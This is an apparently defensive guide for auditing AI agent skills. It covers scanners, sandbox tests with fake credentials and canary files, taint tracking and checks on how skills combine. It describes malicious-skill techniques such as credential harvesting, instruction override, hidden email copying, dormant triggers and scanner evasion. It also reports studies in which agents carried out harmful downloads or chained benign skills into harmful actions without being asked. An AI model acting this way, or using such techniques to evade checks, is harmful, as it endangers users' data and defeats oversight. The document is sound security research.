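The odds before the scan are 50 to 950, or 1 to 19. A flag multiplies them by about 16 for Cisco's scanner, 1.3 for SkillFortify and 15 for AI-Infra-Guard. On these figures, flags from Cisco's scanner and AI-Infra-Guard are about equally informative, even though the two scanners differ greatly in recall. They differ in how informative their clean labels are. A clean label from AI-Infra-Guard would be very informative if its benchmark results held for new skills, but that is not a safe assumption.

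The false-positive rate for Cisco's scanner is uncertain because it is based on only 2 false alarms among 447 benign skills. On the full benchmark, the rate was 0.008, which would mean about 8 false alarms for the same 3 catches. The share of skills that are malicious matters just as much. If only 20 of the 1,000 skills were malicious, close to the 1.9% that Snyk and *ClawdPwned* each counted, about a quarter of the Cisco scanner's flags and fewer than 3% of SkillFortify's would be correct at the original rates. Koi Security's audit of 2,857 ClawHub skills, which Koc and colleagues cite, found 341 malicious ones, or about 12%. At that share, about 69% of the Cisco scanner's flags and 15% of SkillFortify's would be correct.

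### Reading the surrounding repository

Many false alarms occur because a scanner inspects a skill without the project it belongs to. *Context Matters*, which compares flagged skills with their repositories, collected 238,180 skills and examined the verdicts on 27,111 skills from skills.sh that five scanners had all checked. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of these, but all five flagged only 33.

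The researchers then randomly sampled skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own GPT-5.3 analysis had rated high-risk, and obtained the repositories for 2,887 of them. A language model received excerpts from each skill, its project's README and up to three other files. It rated how well the skill matched the project's subject and code, and whether the project itself looked malicious. Only 15 of the skills (0.52%) remained suspicious. The analysis cost about one US cent per skill, or less when the researchers reused parts of the prompt.

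This is good evidence that many alarms have an innocent explanation. For example, if "expense-report" came from the accounting service's own repository, posting the totals would look much less strange, although the log would still need explaining.

But the 0.52% covers only the 15 cases where the skill fitted its repository and the repository itself looked suspicious, so it doesn't estimate how many flagged skills are malicious. It excludes another 121 cases (4.2%) with a low combined score for fit and project maturity, although an auditor would want to read a skill that has little to do with its repository. A good fit doesn't prove honest intent either, since the same person may have written both the skill and the project's documentation.

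Two researchers manually reviewed only 18 repositories and judged all of them benign, which is statistically compatible with a malicious rate of up to about 15%. The analysis also left out ClawHub, whose skills come without a GitHub repository, so the results may not apply to that registry, which has the best-documented malware campaign.

Auditors should consider each skill's context separately. On skills.sh, scanners flagged 19% of skills, but 46% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with a skill installed more than 1,000 times, the share was 61%. Rejecting every repository with a flagged skill would therefore rule out most of the popular ones, which are flagged more often largely because they contain more skills.

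### Using verdicts for triage

Scanner verdicts can help an auditor decide which components to review first and where to start reading, if the auditor records the scanner and its version, the date, the exact version of the component, the files inspected and the severity threshold for each verdict. The auditor should record a missing or failed scan as unknown. Koc and colleagues found 1,580 skills with no VirusTotal result, and someone glancing at the registry could easily mistake the lack of a warning for a clean label.

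The auditor's next step depends on the type of flag. After a known-malware match, the auditor should hold the installation and check which file matched and how many engines recognised it. A match isn't proof, since ClawScan rated as clean 1,847 of the 5,225 skills that VirusTotal flagged. A code-rule finding points to a line, which the auditor can add to the capability inventory and test against the user's task. For a language-model finding, the auditor should read the cited passage and check whether the stated reason is true, because the model may be wrong about the purpose.

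Counting how many scanners flag a skill is a poor substitute for this work. Most flagged skills are flagged by only one scanner, so an auditor who acted only when two agreed would leave most of them unread. Agreement isn't conclusive either, since the skills that *Context Matters* re-examined had all been rated high-risk by two scanners.

A clean verdict can lower a component's priority for review, but only if its exposure is low. Components that handle credentials, send data out or run commands need a manual review whatever the verdict. Wang and colleagues cite research in which deliberate evasion defeated static scanners. Scanners that inspect one skill at a time can also miss harm that arises only when skills work together, and none of the three types observes what a component does when it runs.

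An organisation that scans many components can measure how informative its clean labels are. It can take a random sample of cleared components, have two people review them without seeing the verdicts, and count the problems they find, much as Xiong and Zhang did. If the reviewers find problems at nearly the same rate as in unscanned components, the clean label shouldn't affect the order of review.

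For "expense-report", VirusTotal would probably find nothing, a code rule would flag the key, and a language model might or might not flag the log. Whatever the scanners report, the auditor would start with lines 4 to 6 of `report.py`, because the inventory already shows a credential and two network transmissions there.

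## Running a component in a sandbox

After an auditor has read every file in the "expense-report" folder, two parts of the inventory are still uncertain: what the third-party library puts in the diagnostic log, and whether it also writes files. A sandbox run, in which the auditor executes the skill on an isolated machine and records what happens, can help with both. It also shows how the agent acts on the skill's written instructions.

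But an agent with the same receipts and no skill may also open the files, write a short script and run it. Much of the test procedure therefore aims to distinguish the component's actions from the agent's.

### Setting up the test

The auditor needs a virtual machine or container that holds only the operating system, the agent host and the test data. They save a copy of its initial state and restore it before each run, so that any new file or setting must come from the current session. A container shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a virtual machine is safer for a component that already looks malicious. The only real credential the host needs is a key for the language model, which should have a low spending limit in case the component steals it.

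Recording should start before installation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that told users to download a "driver package", which ran harmful code before they had given the agent any command. Of the 82 hidden malicious skills confirmed in that study, 34 were malicious installers.

The auditor also has to decide how much of the network the component can reach. A component that depends on an online service may stop at the first error if it has no connection, but an open connection could let it send data to strangers or attack other machines. A reasonable compromise is to run mock versions of the expected services and record all other outgoing traffic without forwarding it. But any code the component tries to download will never arrive, so the auditor won't see what that code does.

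Fake credentials show whether a component takes secrets it wasn't given for the task. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) planted them in environment variables, in configuration files, and in the arguments that a skill's documentation provides for logging in. Each fake credential should have a unique value, so that if one turns up in network traffic, the auditor knows where it came from. *SkillSentry* (2026) builds a fake environment around what a skill claims to do, including the services the task needs as well as private files and credentials that the task does not authorise the skill to use.

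The tasks should resemble real requests and must not mention the actions the auditor is watching for. If the prompt tells the agent to "send everything to the developer", the auditor learns nothing about the skill from the transmission.

During each run, the auditor records the programs that start, the files they open or change, the network connections they make, and the host's log of tool calls. The process record shows which program took each action. For example, if the host starts a shell that runs `report.py`, and `report.py` connects to the skill author's log server, the auditor can trace that connection to the skill's script and distinguish it from the host's own connection to the model provider. The auditor can't use the process record to trace actions back to written instructions. If SKILL.md told the agent to upload a file, the agent would do it with its ordinary tools, and the process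 record would look the same as if the agent had decided to upload the file on its own.

A control run can help with those cases. The auditor gives the agent the same task from the same starting state, but without the component. *SkillSentry* reports a finding only if the harmful effect was completed, can be traced to its source, doesn't occur in the control run, and falls outside what the skill declares. The comparison has to cover particular files and addresses, because an agent may use the shell in both runs but has no reason to contact the skill author's log server unless the skill is present. A single difference could still be due to chance, so the credential study ran each of its test conditions three times per skill.

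### How 157 malicious skills were confirmed

*Do Not Mention This to the User* reports the largest test of this kind so far. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and SkillsMP in January 2026. They first searched the files for 14 patterns, such as reading credentials, downloading and running outside code, and sending data to an external address. They also used GPT-5.2 to check the instructions for attempts to override the user, hide directives or steer the agent towards unsafe behaviour. This screening selected 4,287 candidates (4.4%).

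The researchers ran each candidate skill in a container with fake service and login keys, while monitoring tools recorded network traffic, file access and system calls (requests to the operating system). They used the skill's documented entry points and had GPT-5.2 write typical, unusual and adversarial requests. They invoked each skill three to five times with different inputs and stopped execution after 60 seconds.

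A candidate went to manual review if it sent out a fake credential, made unexplained network connections, decoded and ran hidden code, or unexpectedly used administrator rights. That left 762 skills. Two researchers independently examined the logs and code, compared the behaviour with the documentation, and rated their confidence from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both gave it at least a 2. They confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the full collection. Most of the other 605 were legitimate tools with security-related functions, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

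The researchers labelled 632 vulnerabilities in the 157 skills:

| Attack technique | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading and running outside code | 159 | 25.2% |
| Manipulating the agent's decisions | 119 | 18.8% |
| Collecting credentials | 112 | 17.7% |
| Sending data to an outside server | 86 | 13.6% |
| Overriding instructions or safety rules | 39 | 6.2% |
| Leaking the agent's context or other data | 35 | 5.5% |
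| Seven other techniques | 82 | 13.0% |

These shares reflect one campaign more than the registries as a whole, because a single publisher produced 85 of the skills and 370 of the vulnerabilities. Its skills imitated well-known brands and shared a template.

In 110 of the skills, the researchers found outside code being downloaded and run but no attempt to override the agent's instructions. In another 16 they found an attempt to override the instructions but no outside code, and in eight they found both. One email skill told the agent to copy an attacker into every message without telling the user. A network recording of that skill might show only an ordinary connection to the mail service, so the auditor would have to check the recipients in the host's log of tool calls.

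SKILL.md files contained 84.2% of the labelled vulnerabilities. A test that only ran the bundled scripts could therefore miss much of the harmful behaviour.

It is safer to take "confirmed" to mean that recorded behaviour and a reading of the code convinced two reviewers, not that the sandbox recorded every attack in the table. The researchers write that they confirmed credential harvesting only when they saw credentials leave the machine. Yet 43 of the 101 skills labelled with credential harvesting in their statistical test have no label for sending data to an outside server, though some may have sent data in a way that falls under another label.

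The reported precision of 99.6% is also less informative than it looks, because the test left out benign skills that match at least one of the 14 patterns, which are the difficult cases. The researchers measured precision on 150 malicious skills from their confirmed set and 150 benign skills that had matched none of the patterns.

### What the preselection could miss

The other 94,093 skills matched no pattern, and the researchers classified them as likely benign. They ran only a small sample of these, to obtain the 150 benign skills for the precision test. The patterns came from documented incidents and known categories of risk, so an attack unlike any of those could have gone unnoticed. If one in a thousand of the unmatched skills were malicious, there would be another 94 malicious skills, well over half the number confirmed.

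Even if reviewers found no malicious skills in the random sample of 150, up to about 2% of all the skills, or nearly 1,900, could still be malicious. The researchers also replaced 12 skills in the sample because the reviewers disagreed about them.

The sandbox may have missed more than the patterns did. Two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained dormant triggers that hadn't activated within 60 seconds, 4.9% were legitimate security tools, and 1.9% were attacks that needed more than one session. If 93.2% of all the unconfirmed candidates contained dormant triggers, that would be about 3,850 skills, roughly 25 times the number confirmed.

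That estimate is doubtful. The researchers call these skills "dormant malware" in an appendix, but nobody saw the triggers activate. The figures also conflict with the earlier review, in which most of the 605 rejected skills (at least 303) were benign tools, whereas 4.9% of 4,130 is only about 200. The number of malicious skills in the collection is probably above 157, but the study gives no reliable upper limit.

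Preselection is hard to avoid with nearly 100,000 skills, but an auditor with one component can go straight to the sandbox run.

### Following marked data with SkillDetonate

Searching the recorded traffic for a fake key works only if the key is still recognisable. A script might compress or encrypt it, or pass it to another program that sends it later. *Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, a detector that follows the data through these steps. It runs a skill in a sandboxed agent session and judges the skill by its effects on the system, without asking a model whether it seems malicious.

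The detector controls what the session receives when it opens a file. Files in the skill's own folder open normally. For a sensitive file outside that folder, such as a login key, the session receives a marker like `#data1` instead of the contents. All other files outside the folder appear not to exist.

SkillDetonate then follows the marker in three places:

- **Files and processes.** A program that reads marked data becomes marked, and so does every file it writes afterwards. If a second program reads one of those files, it becomes marked too. The detector doesn't need to recognise the data, so compression and encryption make no difference.
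- **Values inside a program.** The detector also follows marked values within a single process, for example when a script encodes a value and sends it straight away.
- **The model's context.** The model sees only `#data1`, never the secret. If it later writes a command that contains `#data1`, the detector knows which file the value came from. The model can't leak the secret by rephrasing it because it never had it.

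Suppose a changed version of "expense-report" read the user's login key, compressed it into a temporary file, and had another program upload that file. SkillDetonate would mark the script when it read the key, the temporary file when the script wrote it, and the uploading program when it read the file. It would then report the upload unless the destination was on a list of trusted addresses. A second rule, for changes to the machine, reports a skill that writes outside approved folders or that installs or runs a program from an untrusted source.

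Some skills create new instructions while they run, so scanning or reading the installed files won't reveal them. SkillDetonate treats files that a skill creates in its own folder as part of the skill. If one of them looks like an instruction file, for example because its name ends in `.md`, SkillDetonate gives it to the agent in the same session and keeps recording as the agent acts on it.

Ji and colleagues tested the detector on synthetic skills from a benchmark called SkillJect and on 622 real malicious skills from *MalSkillBench*. They also made altered copies that kept the harmful behaviour but were designed to get past scanners. For comparison, they ran Cisco's scanner and asked the same agent and model that SkillDetonate uses whether each skill was malicious. The table gives the share of skills that each method flagged, averaged over two sets of altered copies:

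| Skills | SkillDetonate | Cisco's scanner | Agent asked for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic malicious, original | 98% | 64% | 55% |
| Synthetic malicious, altered | 96% | 15% | 65% |
| Real malicious, original | 88% | 99% | 84% |
| Real malicious, altered | 87% | 10% | 68% |
| Synthetic benign, all versions | 2% | 11% | 14% |

Cisco's scanner caught more of the original real samples than SkillDetonate did. Running the skills has the advantage when an author has tried to hide the harmful part, and a scanner's user can't know in advance whether that has happened.

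Both parts of the design contribute to these results. Without the data marking, SkillDetonate still caught 95.8% of the synthetic attacks, but its false-positive rate rose from 2% to 16%, because legitimate skills also open sensitive files and use the network. When it stopped passing new instruction files to the agent, detection fell from 95.3% to 30% on the copies whose real instructions appeared only during the run.

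The 2% false-positive rate is based on very few skills. The percentages are consistent with three false alarms across 50 benign skills, each tested in three versions. Ji and colleagues do not report a false-positive rate for real benign skills, which more often need credentials for legitimate work. A benign skill that reads a key from a protected file and sends it to an accounting service would trigger an alarm unless the auditor had listed the service as trusted.

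The detection rate for real attacks also excludes 81 of the 703 samples in *MalSkillBench* because they could not be reproduced in a single Linux sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, its detection rate on the full 703 would be about 78%.

Testing a skill took about 153 seconds and 14,100 tokens, compared with 21 seconds and 5,600 tokens for Cisco's scanner. Testing 1,000 skills one after another would take about 42 hours. Testing each skill once before installation is still practical, especially if auditors first use a scanner and an inventory to identify the skills that need it most.

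The detector marks data from configured files, but the script in "expense-report" reads its accounting key from an environment variable, so the auditor should plant a recognisable key there as well.

### Testing whether the skill does its job

A skill can be harmless and still not be worth the access it needs. *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) uses control runs to measure what a skill adds. Its tool, SkillAudit, has a language model read SKILL.md and write three tasks that suit the skill. The agent attempts each task with and without the skill, using the same inputs and environment. The prompt states the goal but leaves out the skill's procedure, because including it would give the agent the same help in the run without the skill.

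A second model scores both results against one checklist. The skill's gain on a task is the difference in passed items divided by the length of the list:

```
gain = (items passed with skill − items passed without) / items on the list
```

If the agent passed five of five items with "expense-report" and four of five without it, the gain would be 0.2. The skill's score is the average gain over the three tasks.

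In a test of 226 highly ranked skills, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, passed 94.6% of the items with the skills and 76.3% without them, an average gain of 18.3 percentage points. The gain was 64.8 points on tasks where the agent had passed fewer than half the items without the skill, but only 3.4 points where it had already passed more than 80%. The skills brought no gain on about 42% of tasks and made the result worse on about 4%. On average, they also increased running time and token use.

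The result matters for "expense-report" because a capable agent can probably add up receipts by itself. The skill may help only when the user wants to submit the receipts, since the agent wouldn't otherwise know how to reach the accounting service. If so, someone who only wants totals doesn't need the skill.

A skill can score well and still be unsafe. In the study, gain and safety score were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.11. The email skill that secretly copied in an attacker could have passed every item on an email-writing checklist.

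SkillAudit ran each task once per condition, so a small gain in a single skill's score could be chance. SkillAudit and SkillScope both take their tasks from the skill's own files, so an auditor should add tasks that the intended users care about and, where possible, check the results against known answers.

### What a sandbox run leaves untested

A sandbox run shows only what happened under its particular conditions, which helps explain why Pandey and colleagues recorded far less shell use than the files suggested. A run can miss behaviour because the agent never reaches it, it happens later, or the component recognises the sandbox.

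In most of the real attacks that SkillDetonate missed, the agent read a harmful instruction but didn't follow it. Others depended on a server, key or account that was missing from the test environment. Ji and colleagues suggest training an agent to follow every instruction in a skill, so that more of the skill's branches run. Until such an agent exists, the auditor can use the capability inventory as a checklist and write a task for each action that hasn't occurred. If the agent refuses to start a bundled script, running it directly can show what it does, although this doesn't test the written instructions.

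To detect delayed behaviour, the auditor can run the component for longer, change the machine's date, and start a second session without restoring the disk. The second session can reveal a changed memory file or a background program that a single session would miss. These tests don't cover every possible delay, and Ji and colleagues note that no sandbox is guaranteed to expose behaviour that a component's author has made conditional.

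The choice of model also has a large effect on the results. SkillAudit tested the same suspected risks with three combinations of agent and model, and counted a risk as confirmed if the agent carried out the whole harmful sequence. This happened for 23% of the risks with Claude Code and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 37% with Codex and GPT-5.1, and 53% with Codex and GPT-5.4. The Claude model refused more often. An auditor who tested only with that model could wrongly conclude that the skill is safe, and a colleague might then install it in an agent that refuses less often.

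SkillAudit distinguishes between a refusal by the agent, a risky path that exists but didn't run, and a likely false alarm. An auditor should do the same. If the agent refused, the risk is still in the component, and the test has to be repeated when the organisation changes its model. SkillAudit has a gap because it runs these safety tests only for risks found in its initial file review, so it ran none on the 128 skills without such a finding.

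Repeating a run helps with chance variation. If an action occurs in a fraction *p* of runs, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is:

```
P(seen at least once) = 1 − (1 − p)^n
```

An action that occurs in one run out of five has a 49% chance of appearing at least once in three runs and an 89% chance in ten. If ten runs show nothing, the action could still occur in up to about 26% of runs, with 95% confidence. If an action needs a particular date or an account that the sandbox doesn't provide, repeating the run won't reveal it.

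### A test plan for "expense-report"

The auditor prepares a folder of twelve fake receipts with a known total. Each receipt has an invented shop name that appears nowhere else, which makes its text easy to recognise in the log. A fake tax return is in the neighbouring folder. The environment contains a fake accounting key and an unrelated fake key, and a configuration file contains a third fake key. Mock servers replace the accounting service and the author's log server, so the auditor can read what each receives.

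After recording the installation, the auditor gives the agent these tasks:

| Task | Special conditions | Expected actions | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Add up the March receipts and show me the totals" | None | The agent reads the receipts and shows the right totals | Any posting or log, or any access to the tax return |
| "Submit my March expenses to accounting" | None | One posting to the accounting service, with the totals and its key | A log to the author, or either of the other keys in any transmission |
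| "Submit my March expenses to accounting" | The mock service rejects the posting | The agent tells the user that the submission failed | The agent reports success, or sends the data elsewhere |
| "Do my March expenses" | None | The agent shows the totals or asks what the user wants | A posting without a question, unless company rules allow it |
| "Add up the March receipts and show me the totals" | One receipt contains a sentence asking the agent to create an empty file called `canary.txt` | Correct totals and no new file | `canary.txt` exists |
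| "Summarise these meeting notes" | A new session a day later by the machine's clock, on the disk left by a submission | A summary of the notes | Connections to either mock server, or changed memory or settings files |

The auditor runs each task five times with the skill and five times without it, for a total of 60 sessions. These take about two and a half hours at SkillDetonate's average pace. For the last task, the control runs use a disk from a submission attempt made without the skill. If the organisation uses more than one model, the auditor repeats the tests with each.

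The current version of the skill will fail the first task whenever the agent runs its script, as expected from the inventory. The sandbox run adds information about what the log server receives. If the log contains only error codes, the transmission is still excessive but exposes little. If it contains the names of the invented shops, the library is copying receipt text into the log, and the skill should not run on real receipts until someone has removed the line that does this. If the log is encrypted and the auditor can't read it, they should assume that it could contain anything the script has read.

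The control runs help identify the source of a failure on the fifth task. If the agent creates `canary.txt` only when the skill is present, the skill has made the agent easier to manipulate. If the agent also creates the file without the skill, the weakness is in the agent or its host. The skill might reduce the risk, because `report.py` returns only totals and the model may never see the text of the receipts.

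## Checking which capabilities a set of components has together

The tests so far examine one component at a time, but an agent session usually contains several. Suppose a company rejects any skill that can both read files and send data over the network, because such a skill could leak documents. An employee installs a skill that summarises contracts, which only reads files, and another that posts to the team chat, which only sends data. With Cap(X) for the set of capabilities of X, the rule gives these results:

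```
forbidden                   = {read files, send data}
Cap(contracts)              = {read files}              passes
Cap(chat)                   = {send data}               passes
Cap(contracts) ∪ Cap(chat)  = {read files, send data}   fails
```

The last line is the capability union, meaning everything at least one of the components can do. Each skill passes on its own, but an agent that has both could read a contract and post it in the chat, either because of an injected instruction or because it misunderstood the user.

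### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves a general version of this. The model consists of capabilities, a set *F* of forbidden ones, and rules stating which capabilities together make another one possible. The closure of a set, cl(A), is A plus everything the rules allow it to reach. A set is safe if its closure contains nothing from *F*. Three capabilities and one rule are enough to show that two safe sets can form an unsafe one:

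```
rule: {u1, u2} → f           F = {f}
cl({u1})     = {u1}          safe
cl({u2})     = {u2}          safe
cl({u1, u2}) = {u1, u2, f}   unsafe
```

In the example, u1 is the capability to read files, u2 is the capability to send data, and f is the capability to leak a file. The result depends on the rule requiring both u1 and u2. If every rule had a single precondition, two components together could reach only what at least one of them could reach alone, so checking each component separately would be enough.

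Spera also gives a criterion for any number of components. A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. Components that are safe individually are unsafe together exactly when their combined capabilities include a minimal unsafe set, so an auditor only has to compare those capabilities with a list of such sets. Every subset of a safe set is also safe, so the auditor needs to check again after adding a component but not after removing one. This holds only because components in the model can add capabilities but not take them away. A plugin hook that blocks uploads restricts the other components, so removing it could make a session less safe.

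In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) account for the order of actions by defining a skill's capability space, *G*, as every ordered arrangement of one or more of its distinct capabilities. For the contracts and chat skills, the combined space has four arrangements: read, send, read then send, and send then read. The last two are new because neither skill has them alone, and only "read then send" can leak a contract. The number of new arrangements grows quickly as skills gain capabilities. If two skills have two capabilities each, all different, each skill has 4 arrangements, but their combination has 64, of which 56 are new.

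The researchers state three theorems about this space. First, if the combination is safe, both skills are safe, but two safe skills can form an unsafe combination. Second, when both skills are safe, the combination is unsafe exactly when its new part, which lies outside both individual spaces, contains something unsafe. Third, checking each skill separately therefore cannot detect that unsafe part. All three follow almost directly from the definitions, so they show what separate checks miss but not how often that matters.

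Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied combined privileges for decades. In 1976, Dorothy Denning proposed a model of information flow in which each piece of data has a security class, and a result computed from two pieces gets a class at least as high as either. In 1988, Daryl McCullough showed that two systems can each prevent secret activity from affecting what outsiders observe, but fail to do so when connected.

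The closest parallel is collusion between phone apps. *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques* (2016) describes how an app with permission to read personal data can pass it to another with permission to transmit it. Android did not check whether the second app also had permission to read the data. *MR-Droid*, a later system for finding risky communication between apps, analysed 11,996 apps and 13 million pairs and found real colluding pairs. A phone's operating system passes messages between apps according to fixed rules, but in an agent the language model determines whether one skill's output is used in another, so the same pair of skills can behave differently with a different model.

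### How the number of combinations grows

A set of *n* components contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples:

| Components | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 |
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 |
| 651 | 211,575 | 45,770,725 |

Nobody can test every combination of components by running it. Elish et al. point out in *Identifying Mobile Inter-App Communication Risks* that even for Android apps, where the analysis is automatic, the computation needed for a simple pairwise method grows with the square of the number of apps.

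A union check avoids most of this work because it covers every pair and triple by checking the combined capabilities of all installed components once. Finding which components caused an alarm takes longer. If each forbidden pattern has only two capabilities, the auditor only has to check pairs, since at most two components are needed to supply them. A pattern with three capabilities can require three components, each of which passes alone and in every pair.

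### SkillReact's count of ClawHub pairs

In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how often such combinations are possible in a real registry. They tried to download 5,128 skills from ClawHub and obtained 1,520. Faults in their downloader seem to explain many of the failures, but they cannot rule out that the missing skills differ from the ones they obtained.

Their tool, SkillReact, searches each skill's instructions and code for text patterns that indicate eight capabilities. It then compares the capabilities with ten forbidden combinations. Of the 1,520 skills, 869 (57.2%) already matched a combination alone. The remaining 651 form the 211,575 pairs in the table above, and 47,075 of those pairs (22.25%) matched at least one combination. In the next table, "connect out" means making outgoing network connections, which can fetch data as well as send it:

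| Pattern | Capabilities together | Flagged pairs | Valid in audit, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, connect out | 33,708 | 2 |
| Environment exfiltration | Read environment variables, connect out | 17,808 | 5 |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, connect out | 13,568 | 5 |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, connect out | 6,996 | 5 |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, connect out | 2,968 | 3 |
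| Privilege escalation | Read environment variables, start programs | 1,176 | 9 |
| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | 1,022 | 5 |
| Dropper | Connect out, write files, start programs | 797 | 2 |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, connect out, start programs | 779 | 2 |
| Reverse shell | Accept incoming connections, start programs | 56 | 1 |

The names describe what an attacker could attempt with the capabilities, not attacks that anyone found. Each three-capability pattern contains a shorter one from the list. Under these ten patterns, a set of skills can therefore fail only if one skill or one pair in it already fails, although the researchers mention triples as a possible source of further flags. The longer patterns also flag no additional pairs, and only the dropper has a higher severity rating than every shorter pattern it contains.

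The 22.25% share of flagged pairs mostly reflects how common network access is. SkillReact found outgoing connections in 70.5% of the 1,520 skills, and the share of flagged pairs would fall by 92% without that label. At 22.25%, ten skills picked at random from the 651 would contain about ten flagged pairs among their 45. A check that flags something for nearly every user gives an auditor little help in deciding what to read first.

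The labels are also unreliable. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 relabeled 50 skills, its agreement with the original labels averaged 0.17 on Cohen's kappa. Agreement was 0.50 for outgoing connections but 0.03 for reading files, the label on which the most common pattern depends. SkillReact also counts mentions in prose, so a sentence like "no API keys needed" can count as evidence of credential access.

### What the human audit measured

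Wang, Qian and colleagues sampled 20 flagged cases for each pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each assessed all 200, and a human auditor made the final decisions. A case was valid if both skills actually had the required capabilities and the harm was plausible in some workflow. The auditor judged 39 cases valid. After weighting the patterns by how often they occur, the researchers estimated that 18.2% of flagged cases were valid, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 27.4%.

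This does not mean that 18.2% of pairs are dangerous. The unit in the audit is a hit, meaning one pair matched with one pattern. A pair that matches three patterns counts as three hits, and the 47,075 flagged pairs produced 78,878 of them. The conversion to pairs goes as follows:

```
valid hits                    0.182 × 78,878   ≈ 14,356
if each is a different pair   14,356 / 211,575 ≈ 6.78% of pairs
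if validity is the same
for pairs as for hits         0.182 × 22.25%   ≈ 4.05% of pairs
```

The number of risky pairs cannot exceed the number of valid hits, so the estimate gives a maximum of 6.78%. At the top of the interval, the same calculation gives a maximum of about 10%. The figure could also be below 4.05%, because valid hits may cluster in pairs that match several patterns. All of these figures leave out risky pairs that SkillReact failed to flag.

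The estimate depends on few judgements. Data exfiltration accounts for 43% of all hits, and the auditor accepted two of its 20 cases. Accepting one more would have raised the overall share by about two percentage points. The only auditor saw both models' markings before deciding and never overruled them in the 159 cases where they agreed. That could mean the models were right, or that their answers influenced the auditor. Most flags are probably false or harmless in context, but measuring the exact share would require a second auditor who hasn't seen the markings.

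### Whether models act on a combination

An agent may have the capabilities needed for a harmful action and still not carry it out. Wang, Qian and colleagues therefore gave models a shell, a file-reading tool and a pair of skills, turned off permission prompts, and recorded which commands the models issued. They did not check whether the commands would have succeeded.

The first trials used short descriptions of capabilities instead of real skills. The models issued a forbidden call in 17 of 81 trials, and in none of the 27 where the request came from an injected instruction. The researchers then used 13 real pairs that match the dropper pattern, all including the same popular skill for a notes app, and asked directly for the harmful action of downloading and running a program. Claude Haiku 4.5 issued at least the download in all 39 trials and the whole sequence in 36. In a stricter rerun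 with three of the pairs, Haiku issued the whole sequence in all nine trials, Claude Opus 4.7 issued only the download in eight and refused once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

These trials show that models differ, but not that the pair of skills had any effect. To test that, the researchers kept the request the same and changed only the skills in the prompt. They ran six models from other companies three times per condition and judged their written responses:

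| Skills in the prompt | Responses that complied, of 18 |
|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| The notes skill | 12 |
| Its partner | 11 |
| An unrelated pair | 12 |
| The flagged pair | 11 |

Models complied most often with no skills, and the flagged pair led to no more compliance than either skill alone or an unrelated pair. The drop from 17 to 11 is weak evidence that skills make models more cautious, because 18 responses from six models are a small sample. But the models were responding to the request, and nothing in the table suggests that the combination of skills caused the harm.

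The result also weakens an assumption behind the union. Wang, Qian and colleagues write that a combination determines which capabilities the agent can reach, but in their tool-call trials the shell came from the host, not from the skills. Pandey and colleagues point out that skills in ordinary use also run with the access their session already has. Installing the contracts and chat skills in a session with a shell and network access adds instructions for reading and sending, but the agent could already do both. The union describes what an agent can reach only if the host limits the agent to what its components provide.

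The control does not test what happens when nobody asks for the harmful action, which is the situation that matters most to an honest user. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 cases in a simulated environment. In each case, one skill can find a target, such as a device or an account, and another can act on it. Given a neutral request, agents made the harmful change in 33.6% of trials with both skills, 1.4% with only the second, and 0% with only the first or with neither.

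The contrast is less striking than it looks, because a trial counted as harmful only if the agent acted on the target that the first skill had found, which largely rules out success with one skill. The 33.6% is still a useful measure of how often agents joined the two steps without being told to. It is an average over nine models, which ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

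Zhou and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between matched and random pairs of skills. Each matched pair consisted of unmodified public skills whose capabilities together covered a particular harmful behaviour. When the agent was given only a harmless task, the harm occurred for 17.0% of matched pairs and 3.1% of random pairs. Capabilities therefore help to predict which pairs are risky, but most matched pairs did nothing harmful.

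Together, these studies support a narrower claim than SkillReact's headline suggests. Some agents connect the steps of two harmless skills in a harmful way, which an audit of each skill alone would miss. But an agent that carries out a harmful request may not need the skills at all, so restricting the host's own tools and choosing a more careful model could prevent more harm than removing one of the two skills.

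### An install-time check

Wang, Qian and colleagues turn the union into a check that runs whenever a user installs something. It needs a stored capability set for each component and a list of forbidden patterns, each with a severity:

1. Form the union of the capabilities of all installed components.
2. Add the capabilities of the new component.
3. List each forbidden pattern that the larger union contains and the earlier one did not.
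4. Block the installation if any pattern on the list is critical, warn the user if there are only less severe ones, and otherwise allow it.
5. For each installed component, report any pattern that it satisfies together with the new one but that neither satisfies alone, and show the evidence for each capability.

If the contracts skill is already installed, adding the chat skill completes the data exfiltration pattern. SkillReact's list rates this as high but not critical, so the user would get a warning that names both skills. The check took less than a millisecond per installation on the full collection of 1,520 skills, because it only compares stored sets.

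Blocking installations automatically seems premature. SkillReact rates five of the ten patterns as critical, and the auditor accepted at most a quarter of the sampled hits for each of those five. A match for a critical pattern is still a good reason to have someone read the evidence from step 5 before installation.

Step 3 can also miss a later skill that sends files somewhere else. Once the user has accepted the chat skill, the union already contains both reading and sending, so the later skill adds no new pattern. Only step 5 would report it, so an auditor should run that step even when step 4 allows the installation.

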